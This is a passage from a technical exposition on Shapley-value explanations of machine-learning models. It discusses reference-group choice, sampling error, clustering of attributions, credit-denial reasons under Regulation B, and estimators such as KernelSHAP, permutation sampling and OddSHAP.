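Suppose $f_{both}$ rejects a woman who is not a good lifter. When she is compared with the applicants it accepts, who are all men and good lifters, each feature gets an attribution of −0.5. When she is compared with all applicants, each feature gets only −0.25, because half of the applicants are also rejected and comparing her with them adds zeros to the average.

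In a larger model, these extra comparisons can also hide a feature completely. Merrick and Taly's Lending Club model gave a high-income borrower a default probability of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. They compared the borrower with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only:

| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
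| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Three features that seem irrelevant in the comparison with all applicants contribute 0.07 of the 0.23 difference in predicted risk in the comparison with accepted applicants. Sampling error can't explain this, since all the 95% confidence intervals are within ±0.0007. Debt-to-income ratio has an attribution of zero in the comparison with all applicants because positive and negative attributions cancel out. The ratio raises the borrower's predicted risk by 0.04 relative to one group with 24% of the applicants, but lowers it by 0.06 relative to another with 14%.

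Merrick and Taly picked this borrower because the rejection looked counterintuitive, so the case shows that the contrast can matter but not how often it does. They also give inconsistent sizes for the accepted group, 15% of applications in the main text and 20% in the appendix.

An analyst who selects references based on the model's decisions is still using the marginal game, because the reference distribution is the same for every coalition.

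### Looking for a neutral reference

Some researchers would rather find a reference that carries no information, so that nobody has to choose a contrast. A common candidate is an input with every feature set to zero. Chen and colleagues show that attributions can then depend on how the data are coded, using a linear model of height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1, and the model is changed to match, his gender gets −10. The predictions are identical, but the analyst has unintentionally changed the contrast, because the all-zeros reference is now a woman instead of a man.

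Chen and colleagues add that a neutral reference may not exist. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) tries to define one for language models, using the example of the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a model classifies as negative. Lu's ranking puts "plot" second among the words that support this label. But if "plot" and "confusing" are replaced with "practice" and "brief", the model gives the resulting sentence, "practice is fun but brief", a 0.51 probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" gives "plot is fun but brief" and lowers the probability to 0.03. "Plot" therefore gets −0.48 for this step, because the negative label is much more likely with "practice" in its place.

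Lu's remedy is to use replacements that are uninformative about the label. In symbols, a replacement $x'_i$ should satisfy

$$p(y \mid x'_i) = p(y),$$

so that knowing the replacement doesn't change the probability of the label $y$. The aim is to minimise the bias that replacements introduce towards or away from the prediction. Lu approximates this with weights based on uncertainty and reports good results on several language tasks. But the ranking that Lu treats as correct for the film review came from testing rankings that researchers had suggested, so it partly reflects human judgement. The condition also doesn't guarantee that a replacement is neutral in combination with other words, as Lu acknowledges.

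A feature with few possible values may have no replacement that meets the condition. Under $f_{both}$, the moving company hires 50% of all applicants, but 56% of men, no women, all good lifters and no bad lifters. None of these rates equals 50%, so neither feature has a neutral value. Even a neutral reference is a contrast. It can explain why the model reached a decision instead of remaining undecided, but a rejected applicant probably wants to know why she didn't get the job.

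### How many references to draw

Once the analyst has chosen a group, she usually has to work with a sample from it. By Proposition 1, the attribution of a feature is a mean over references, so the ordinary formula for the uncertainty of a mean applies. Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence interval for feature $i$ is

$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of references, $\bar{\phi}_i$ is the mean of feature $i$'s single-reference attributions, and $s_i$ is their standard deviation. An analyst who keeps the attributions for each reference, instead of only their mean, already has everything required to use the formula.

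For the applicant $(1,1)$ under $f_{both}$, with references drawn from all applicants, "male" gets an attribution of 0.5 against a woman and 0 against a man. Since 10% of the references are women, the attributions have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is typically about ±0.029.

The same formula also covers a different source of error. With many features, the analyst can't average over every order in which features can join, so she samples some orders at random. Suppose she uses just one random order for each reference. Against a woman, "male" now gets 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. The expected mean is still 0.05, but the separate values vary more. Writing $G$ for the sampled orders, $R$ for the reference and $\hat{\phi}_i$ for the resulting estimate,

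$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\phi}_i) = \operatorname{Var}_R\left[\phi_i(v_R)\right] + \mathbb{E}_R\left[\operatorname{Var}_G(\hat{\phi}_i \mid R)\right].$$

In the example, the differences between references contribute 0.0225 to the variance and the random orders contribute 0.025. The standard deviation of the estimates includes both parts, so the interval widens to about ±0.043.

This only works if the estimates are unbiased and the analyst draws new orders for each reference, independently of the reference itself. If she reuses one order in which "male" joins first, "male" gets 0 against everybody. The interval is then 0 ± 0, although the true value is 0.05. (For KernelSHAP's regression, Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that the estimates are unbiased.)

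Their bicycle model shows how large the error can be in practice. They explained a prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on May 8, 2012:

| Feature | Interval with 100 references | Interval with the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | −36 to 15 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Working day | −1 to 12 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

The hour appeared to lower the prediction by about 10 rentals with 100 references, but raised it by about 3 with the full test set. The official KernelSHAP software at the time displayed a warning when a user supplied more than 100 references.

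(One of their figures for the working day must be wrong or come from another sample. They report a mean of 8 with 100 references, but the interval from −1 to 12 is centred on 5.5.)

Because the width of the interval depends on $\sqrt{N}$, making it ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many references. To get an interval of $\pm h$, the analyst needs roughly

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\, s_i}{h}\right)^2.$$

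The interval of −36 to 15 implies a standard deviation of about 130 for the hour. Narrowing the interval to ±5 rentals would take about 2,600 references. Humidity varies much less from one reference to another and would need only about 70. A fixed default of 100 therefore can't suit every feature, though the figure of 2,600 comes from a single prediction and isn't a general recommendation. The analyst can estimate $s_i$ from a small trial sample and then calculate how many references she needs.

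The trial sample can be misleading if only a few references matter. In the moving company example, a sample of 20 applicants has a 12% chance of including no women. "Male" then gets an attribution of 0 for every sampled reference, so the formula gives a zero-width interval around the wrong answer.

Ranking features requires a separate calculation. To check whether lifting really gets more credit than being male, the analyst can subtract one attribution from the other for each reference and apply the formula to the differences. Comparing the two attributions' intervals is less reliable, because both attributions come from the same references and may be correlated.

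### When the mean hides the pattern

A precise mean can still be a poor summary. In the bicycle example, the hour's mean attribution is close to zero, yet the hour has the largest absolute attribution of the five features in over 60% of the single-reference games.

To find out what the mean conceals, Merrick and Taly used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts the references into a fixed number of groups so that the attributions within each group are as similar as possible. With five groups, they found:

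| Share of references | Base value | Hour | Temperature | Working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 0 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 3 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 13 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −28 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 16 |

The 9 p.m. hour adds 140 rentals compared with the quietest times, presumably at night, and subtracts 247 compared with the busiest. These effects almost cancel when weighted by group size. If we average the absolute values of the group means instead, the hour gets 95 and temperature gets 47. The hour therefore matters about twice as much as temperature in a typical comparison, even though the ordinary means of 3 and 47 make it look negligible.

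The Adult income model has a similar problem. Merrick and Taly explained a low score of about 0.06 for a person with an unusually high level of education. Clustering the references from the data shows why capital gain dominates with uniform references but gets very little with references from the data:

| References | Base value | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
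| Uniform | 0.82 | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| All data | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Group of 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Group of 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Group of 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Group of 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Group of 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Over half of the people in the data have scores much like this person's, so comparing this person with them explains very little. Capital gain matters only in comparison with the 4.4% of people whose scores are close to 1. The uniform references show almost nothing but this effect of capital gain, while averaging over the data reduces it to −0.03. A random sample of 50 references would include nobody from this group about one time in ten.

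Education has a mean of only −0.01, but it raises the person's score compared with the group of 28.0% and lowers it sharply compared with the group of 2.1%, perhaps because the people in the 2.1% group have even more education.

Merrick and Taly's choice of five groups was arbitrary. A single group would give only the overall mean, while one group per reference would leave the attributions unsummarised. The algorithm groups references by their attributions rather than their features, so to describe a group the analyst has to look at which references it contains. She also shouldn't rely too much on the confidence intervals within groups, because the algorithm deliberately puts similar values together.

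Clustering isn't always necessary, but Merrick and Taly recommend at least plotting the single-reference attributions and checking their variance or interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the values) before reporting the mean. An analyst can also show the attributions for a few representative references.

### Explaining why a lender refused credit

US credit rules contain a direct counterpart to the choice of reference group. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two methods for selecting these reasons when the lender uses a credit score. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score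 was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The two averages can lead to different reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 100 points to pass:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 46 |
| Debt | 25 | 42 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 22 | 25 |
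| Total | 75 | 102 | 103 |

The applicant's main problem is debt (a 17-point shortfall) when compared with people who only just passed, but payment history (a 16-point shortfall) when compared with all applicants.

These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. A points system has no interactions, so in the marginal game each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the references' average points for it. The commentary's two methods therefore use the same game with different reference groups.

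The CFPB also allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. Merrick and Taly's group of all accepted applicants is neither of the two groups in the commentary, so a lender that used it would have to check that the results were similar enough. For their Lending Club borrower, recently opened accounts and address would be the leading reasons whether the references were all applicants or only accepted ones. Debt-to-income ratio would be a plausible third reason only with accepted applicants as references. The choice of references could therefore change the notice, since the number of reasons is not fixed under the commentary and up to four may be helpful.

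The commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored. This is an argument against using the conditional game for these notices, because that game can credit a feature the model ignores.

When a credit model contains interactions, as modern ones often do, a factor has no separate score to compare with an average. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem at the bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They point out that selecting reasons is straightforward for additive models but difficult even for a linear model with interactions. They use Baseline Shapley, which they prefer to other Shapley methods because it only requires running the model on composite inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how the method combines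 related features into factors that a lender can explain to an applicant, such as credit history. These factors are the players in a single-reference game whose reference input is the profile of an approved applicant.

The same paper reconstructs a score for judging the notices this method produces. It replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with those of the approved profile and measures how the change in the credit score correlates with the share of the notice's reasons that are in the group. Among notices of the same length, the one that lists the factors with the largest average Baseline Shapley values always gets the best result. A good result therefore can't confirm that Baseline Shapley was the right method or that the lender chose a suitable profile.

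A lender can avoid depending on one profile by averaging over several. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes a weighted average over applicants who passed, so every replacement value comes from a real successful application. The attributions add up exactly to the average gap in scores between the applicant and the references, but the paper stresses that this doesn't show the references were appropriate.

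It also warns against adding up feature attributions to get a factor's attribution. Suppose a lender approves only people with a low balance, a high credit limit and a steady income. An applicant fails on all three, and the reference passes on all three. Each feature gets −1/3, so balance and limit together get −2/3. If the lender treats balance and limit as one factor, there are only two players, and each gets −1/2. The lender therefore has to form the factors before computing the Shapley values. Even then, the applicant can't tell from a large attribution for the combined factor whether the balance or the limit was the problem.

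According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an April 2026 rule removed liability for practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. A May 2026 rule reduced the data that lenders report on small-business loans. It dropped the reporting of denial reasons, but the summary lists no change to the separate notices that applicants receive. The CFPB had not yet added the amendments to its online text, which dated from August 2024, so lenders should check the new version before relying on the comment about comparison groups.

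The April rule took effect on July 21, and Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two organisations challenged it in court in October. Their complaint concerns the rule's three subjects, not the reasons for denial. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency had also withdrawn a 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. That withdrawal left the requirement to give reasons in place.

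### Checks before reporting an attribution

Anyone who publishes an attribution should describe the reference group precisely enough for someone else to sample from it. "Background data" is too vague, and even "accepted applicants" needs an acceptance threshold and a date. Someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on a feature can choose references that make that feature's attribution small, so auditors should choose the references themselves or at least inspect them.

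The base value should appear with the attributions. In the Lending Club case, base values of 0.14 and 0.05 show that the two sets of attributions explain different gaps. The base value can also be used to check the sample. Computing it takes one model run per reference, while an exact single-reference game with five features takes up to 32. The analyst can therefore often compute the mean prediction for the whole group and compare it with the mean for her sample. A large difference means that the sample is unrepresentative, but a small one doesn't guarantee that every attribution is accurate.

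Checking that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value will not reveal a bad sample of references. The sum is exact for each reference, so it is also exact for any average of them if the base value comes from the same sample.

A more direct check is to repeat the calculation with a fresh sample. For the hour in the bicycle model, the difference between the attributions from two independent samples of 100 references would have a standard deviation of about 18 rentals, several times the attribution itself. If the sign or the ranking of the main features changes between samples, the analyst needs more references before reporting either.

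## Estimating the values from model queries: permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

The moving company's analyst defines the game by choosing an output, a rule for replacing absent features and a group of references. An exact calculation then requires the payoffs of all $2^d$ coalitions, because every payoff has a nonzero weight in the formula, so one unknown payoff could change the attributions by any amount. In the marginal game, each payoff is an average over the references, so explaining a single prediction with 20 features and 100 references takes over 100 million model runs.

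For larger models, the analyst has to estimate the values from a sample of coalitions. The estimators described here only require running the model on inputs she chooses, so they work with any model.

### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which features can join, so a natural estimate is an average over a random sample of orders. IME works this way. To estimate the attribution of feature $i$, Štrumbelj and Kononenko repeat these steps $m$ times:

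1. Draw a random order of the features and a random reference input.
2. Build a composite input that has the explained input's values for the features ahead of $i$ in the order and the reference's values for all the others.
3. Switch feature $i$ to its value in the explained input and record the change in the model's output.

The average of the recorded changes is an unbiased estimate of the attribution. Its variance is $\sigma_i^2/m$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single change, so halving the typical error requires four times as many samples. If the output is a probability, each change lies between −1 and 1, and the variance of a single change is at most 1. At that maximum, getting 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value requires about 65,000 samples per feature, with two model runs per sample, regardless of the number of features.

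The variance is usually much lower. For the applicant $(1,1)$ under $f_{both}$, with references drawn from all applicants, the change for "male" has a variance of 0.0475, so about 3,000 samples give the same accuracy. The change for "good lifter" has a variance of 0.2475 and needs about 16,000.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the method on 23 data sets with eight types of classifier, and the highest variance for any feature was 0.44. On small synthetic data sets, where they could compute the exact values, about 1,000 samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000 all the estimates were very close to the exact values. Models that had learned little needed few samples because their output hardly varied. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but one model took over an hour on a data set with 279 features.

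QII uses a sampling procedure that Lundberg and Lee describe as nearly identical to IME's, so its error also falls with the square root of the number of samples.

A variant by Castro, Gómez and Tejada uses each random order for all the features. The analyst starts with no features present, adds them one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. According to a 2022 survey of these algorithms by Chen and colleagues, this halves the number of payoffs, because the payoff after one feature joins is also the payoff before the next one does. The attributions also add up to the correct total. IME's separate estimates, however, let the analyst use more samples for the features with the highest variance, which Chen and colleagues call adaptive sampling. In the moving company example, she would use more samples for "good lifter" than for "male".

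### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions together by fitting a simple model to the payoffs. The inputs of this simple model are indicators, one per feature, equal to 1 if the feature is present in the coalition and 0 if it is absent. Its prediction for a coalition $S$ is therefore a constant plus one number for each present feature:

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

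This model has no interactions, so it usually can't match every payoff. Lundberg and Lee choose the numbers that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < d} w(|S|)\,\left[v(S) - g(S)\right]^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\, (d-s)}.$$

The formula for $w$ gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions. The regression must therefore fit both exactly, so $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$, and $\phi_0$ plus all the attributions equals $v(N)$.

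With four features, the weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 |

With two or three features all the weights are equal, so four is the smallest number of features for which their shape matters.

To see why these weights give Shapley values, subtract the base value from every payoff, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and write $\phi(S)$ for the sum of the attributions in $S$. At the minimum, the constraint on the total requires that

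$$\sum_{S \ni i,\; S \neq N} w(|S|)\,\left[v(S) - \phi(S)\right] = \lambda,$$

with the same constant $\lambda$ for every feature $i$. Now subtract the equation for another feature $j$. The coalitions that contain both features cancel. The rest come in pairs, $T \cup \{i\}$ and $T \cup \{j\}$, where $T$ contains neither feature:

$$\sum_{T} w(|T|+1)\,\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\right] = (\phi_i - \phi_j) \sum_T w(|T|+1).$$

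There are $\binom{d-2}{t}$ sets $T$ of size $t$, and their weights add up to $1/d$ for every size from 0 to $d-2$. The sum on the right is therefore $(d-1)/d$. Dividing by it gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_T \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\right].$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences between features and the same total, so they are identical. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

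The moving company's case is small enough to solve by hand. For $f_{both}$ at $(1,1)$, with all applicants as references, the payoffs above the base value are 0 for "male", 0.4 for "good lifter" and 0.5 for both. Each feature on its own has weight 1/2. The attributions must add up to 0.5, so the attribution of "good lifter" is $0.5 - \phi_{male}$, and the sum to minimise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0 - \phi_{male})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\left(0.4 - (0.5 - \phi_{male})\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_{male}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\phi_{male} - 0.1)^2.$$

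Its derivative, $2\phi_{male} - 0.1$, is zero at $\phi_{male} = 0.05$, which leaves 0.45 for "good lifter".

The fitted model's coefficients are the exact Shapley values, but the model is still off by 0.05 for each feature on its own because of the interaction. A poor fit is therefore no sign that KernelSHAP needs more samples.

### How LIME differs

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, also fits a linear model to presence indicators by weighted least squares. It weights each composite input according to its similarity to the explained input, and can penalise complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME sets both the weights and the penalty heuristically, and that its attributions are not in general Shapley values. The attributions may also not add up to the prediction.

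An example with four features shows the effect of the weights. Suppose a hiring model accepts any applicant who has a driving licence and at least one of three kinds of experience. The applicant has all four features, and the reference input has none. With KernelSHAP's weights, the licence gets 3/4 and each kind of experience gets 1/12. If the analyst keeps the two constraints but gives every other coalition equal weight, the licence gets 13/16 and each kind of experience gets 1/16. Both sets of attributions use all 16 payoffs and add up to 1, so more queries wouldn't remove the difference. LIME's own weights would give different attributions again, depending on its settings.

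LIME also needs a rule for absent features. For text it deletes the word, and for images it replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP can therefore disagree because of the replacement values as well as the weights or the penalty.

### One regression for several games

KernelSHAP's derivation holds for any payoffs, so the regression doesn't determine what replaces an absent feature. If the analyst enters the single-reference or conditional payoffs for $f_{both}$ instead of the marginal ones, the same calculation returns the Shapley values of the game with those payoffs. Chen and colleagues list published versions of KernelSHAP for both marginal and conditional payoffs, so readers can't tell which game an analyst used from the name "KernelSHAP" alone.

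### The 2017 experiments

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They explained one input for each tree and repeated the estimates 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer model runs, particularly with a lasso penalty, which pushes small coefficients to zero. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. The chart of results shows only one feature per tree, so it is little evidence of how large KernelSHAP's advantage is for other models.

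They also asked people to divide credit in two short stories. In the first, a sickness score is 5 with either a fever or a cough but only 2 with both, so a patient with both has a Shapley value of 1 for each symptom. In the second, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earn $5, the highest of their scores, which gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. A final experiment used attributions to choose which pixels to remove so that a handwritten 8 would look like a 3 to a neural network. Over 20 images, better estimates of SHAP values led to larger changes in the network's output. Only the decision-tree experiment measured how accurately KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values of a given game.

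### Bias and variance

When there are many features, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fits the regression to that sample. The original paper includes no formula for the resulting error or guidance on how many coalitions to draw.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the error by building a version of KernelSHAP that is easier to analyse. The regression solution depends on how often each pair of features appears together in the sampled coalitions and on the payoffs of those coalitions. The expected frequency of each pair is known, since it depends only on the number of features. Their version uses this known value and estimates only the part that involves the payoffs. The resulting estimator is unbiased, and its variance is proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ sampled coalitions.

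The unbiased version turned out to be far less accurate. If a game has no interactions, the original regression finds the exact attributions as soon as it has enough different coalitions. The unbiased version doesn't, because its payoffs reflect the features that happened to be in the sample and its other term doesn't. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions from each of four data sets and measured how many samples each version needed for the same error. The table shows these numbers relative to the best version:

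| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In repeated runs on a census prediction, nearly all of the original version's error was variance, and its bias was negligible.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, later proved that the original version's estimates are approximately normal in large samples, with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Merrick and Taly had left open whether these estimates are unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich showed that the estimate has no well-defined expected value, because a random sample can contain too few different coalitions for the regression to have a unique solution. In a game with four players, their formula for the error closely matched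 the results of 1,000 runs with as few as 256 samples. This doesn't show that sampling saves computation, since the game has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones.

Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. With the original version of KernelSHAP, the analyst can estimate the standard error from several smaller batches of $m$ coalitions each. She multiplies the variance between the batch estimates by $m/n$ to get the variance for all $n$ coalitions.

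### Why sampling in pairs helps

The paired versions in the table add the complement of every sampled coalition, meaning the features that the coalition leaves out. Paired permutation sampling follows each random order with its reverse. Other papers call this antithetic sampling. Pairing made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average in Covert and Lee's comparison.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired sampling gives exact Shapley values if the game has no interactions among three or more features. Permutation sampling then needs only one order and its reverse, while KernelSHAP needs $d-1$ suitably different coalitions and their complements.

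Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found a more general explanation. Any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{odd}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{even}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. Whatever credit it gives a feature in one order, it takes away in the reversed order. For $f_{both}$ with all applicants as references, the parts are:

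| Features present | Payoff | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| male | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| good lifter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| male, good lifter | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the odd part, "male" adds 0.05 and "good lifter" adds 0.45 in either order, so one order is enough to find their values. In the original game, "male" adds 0 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so an estimate from a single order is wrong.

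Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, paired sampling makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, so errors in the irrelevant even part can't affect the attributions. This is also why interactions between two features cause no error with paired sampling. Apart from effects that a linear model can already represent, these interactions belong entirely to the even part.

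Pairing doesn't always save queries. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that it never increases the variance, but they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, and the pairs need twice as many payoffs. Covert and Lee account for the extra payoffs in a theorem about their unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but the theorem requires a condition that some games may not meet. If a game has almost no even part, a coalition's payoff nearly determines its complement's, so querying both adds little information. In Fumagalli and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 payoffs, however, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling on every data set.

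### Newer estimators and their measured errors

Three recent methods are designed to give more accurate estimates from the same number of payoffs. All three are consistent, meaning their estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the number of payoffs grows.

**LeverageSHAP** (Musco and Witter, 2025) keeps KernelSHAP's linear regression but samples coalitions by their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each one can influence the regression. As a result, it draws every coalition size equally often, whereas KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often. With 15 features, for example, a third of KernelSHAP's draws contain either one feature or all but one, compared with a seventh of LeverageSHAP's.

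**RegressionMSR**, by Witter and colleagues (2025), first fits boosted decision trees to the sampled payoffs and computes the trees' exact Shapley values, which is easy to do. Because the trees don't match the game perfectly, the method also estimates the Shapley values of the remaining errors and adds them to those of the trees. Shapley values are linear in the game, so the sum estimates the game's Shapley values even if the trees fit badly.

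**OddSHAP**, by Fumagalli and colleagues, samples coalitions in pairs and uses boosted trees only to find the most important interactions in the odd part. It then adds these interactions to KernelSHAP's regression, limiting the number of terms to about a tenth of the number of payoffs. If there are fewer than ten payoffs per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight sets of predictions, using about 100 payoffs per feature. These are some of the mean squared errors, in millionths:

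| | Film reviews | House prices | Images | Cancer | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 14 | 15 | 16 | 30 | 79 |
| Payoffs used | 1,440 | 1,722 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 750 | 28,000 | 120 | 22,000 | 47,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 5,300 | 120 | 110 | 3,500 |
| LeverageSHAP | 77 | 340 | 35 | 32 | 620 |
| Trees without correction | 360 | 33 | 46 | 420 | 700 |
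| RegressionMSR | 31 | 13 | 10 | 300 | 240 |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 0.51 | 13 | 4.2 | 58 |

The columns have different output scales, so only numbers within a column are comparable. In the health survey, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 0.06 with permutation sampling and 0.008 with OddSHAP. RegressionMSR is slightly better than OddSHAP on the film reviews and images, where the models are neural networks. Its correction reduces the squared error of the trees by a factor of more than ten for the film reviews but by less than a third for the cancer data. The comparison doesn't include the original KernelSHAP, so the table doesn't show how much leverage scores improve on it.

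Another method in the study, a fixed design that assumes no interactions among five or more features, had an error of 0.64 on the cancer data, even smaller than OddSHAP's. But on the film reviews its error was 1,600, more than twice that of permutation sampling. The assumption was nearly true for the tree models but not for the neural networks.

These budgets count payoffs, not model runs. For the tabular data, each payoff was an average over 50 references, so the 5,864 payoffs in the health survey took about 293,000 model runs. The true values were computed with the same 50 references, so the errors exclude any error from sampling references.

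OddSHAP's advantage may not extend to models with hundreds of features. In Chen and colleagues' earlier benchmark of boosted-tree models, paired KernelSHAP was the most accurate method with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, IME with adaptive sampling was one of the two fastest methods to converge, probably because it used few samples on features that hardly mattered. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest data set also affected the adaptive methods least. The comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues didn't include adaptive sampling and went up to only 101 features.

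An analyst who has to explain many predictions could instead use FastSHAP, which trains a separate model to output the attributions directly. Computing each explanation is then very fast, but Chen and colleagues note that the attributions are imperfect and vary from one training run to another.

### Telling estimation error from a difference of game

If an analyst runs KernelSHAP twice on the same game and changes only the random seed, any difference between the attributions is estimation error.

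Checking that the attributions add up to the right total doesn't show whether they are accurate, because KernelSHAP's constraints and permutation sampling with whole orders both guarantee that total. In a game with five players, Mayer and Wüthrich estimated the values from one order and its reverse. Their estimates for the last three players were −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, which add up to 0.27, as do the true values of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78.

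If two methods disagree, the analyst can increase the number of queries to see whether the gap persists. For example, suppose two analysts explain $f_{both}$ at $(1,1)$ with IME's sampling procedure. The first draws whole applicants as references, and the second draws each feature separately. The true attribution of "male" is 0.05 for the first analyst and 0.075 for the second.

| Samples for each analyst | True gap | Standard error of the estimated gap |
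|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.003 |

With 100 samples each, the analysts can't tell whether they are estimating the same quantity. With 10,000 each, the gap between their estimates is about seven times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

A gap that persists can have other causes. Two runs may use different fixed samples of references, and drawing more coalitions doesn't correct for that. A lasso penalty, an option in the SHAP software, or a tree model without a correction can also leave a lasting bias. The analyst can rule out these causes by giving both estimators the same references and turning off the penalty. She can also compare the exact base values. If they differ, the games differ too, but equal base values don't prove that the games are the same, since the marginal and conditional games have the same base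 value.

With ten features, for example, she can avoid the problem by computing all 1,024 payoffs of each game. Any remaining difference then comes from the payoffs themselves.

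## Algorithms for trees and differentiable models, and what they compute

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling only need to run the moving company's model. If the model consists of decision trees or is a neural network, an algorithm can use the model's internal structure, which is much faster and usually avoids the error from sampling coalitions. However, only some of these algorithms compute the Shapley values of the marginal game. Others use a different game or replace the Shapley value with a related value.

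### Interventional TreeSHAP

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which contains a score. Random forests average the scores of many trees, and gradient-boosted trees add them up. Shapley values are linear in the model, so the attributions for the whole ensemble are the same average or sum of the attributions for its individual trees, and an algorithm can process one tree at a time.

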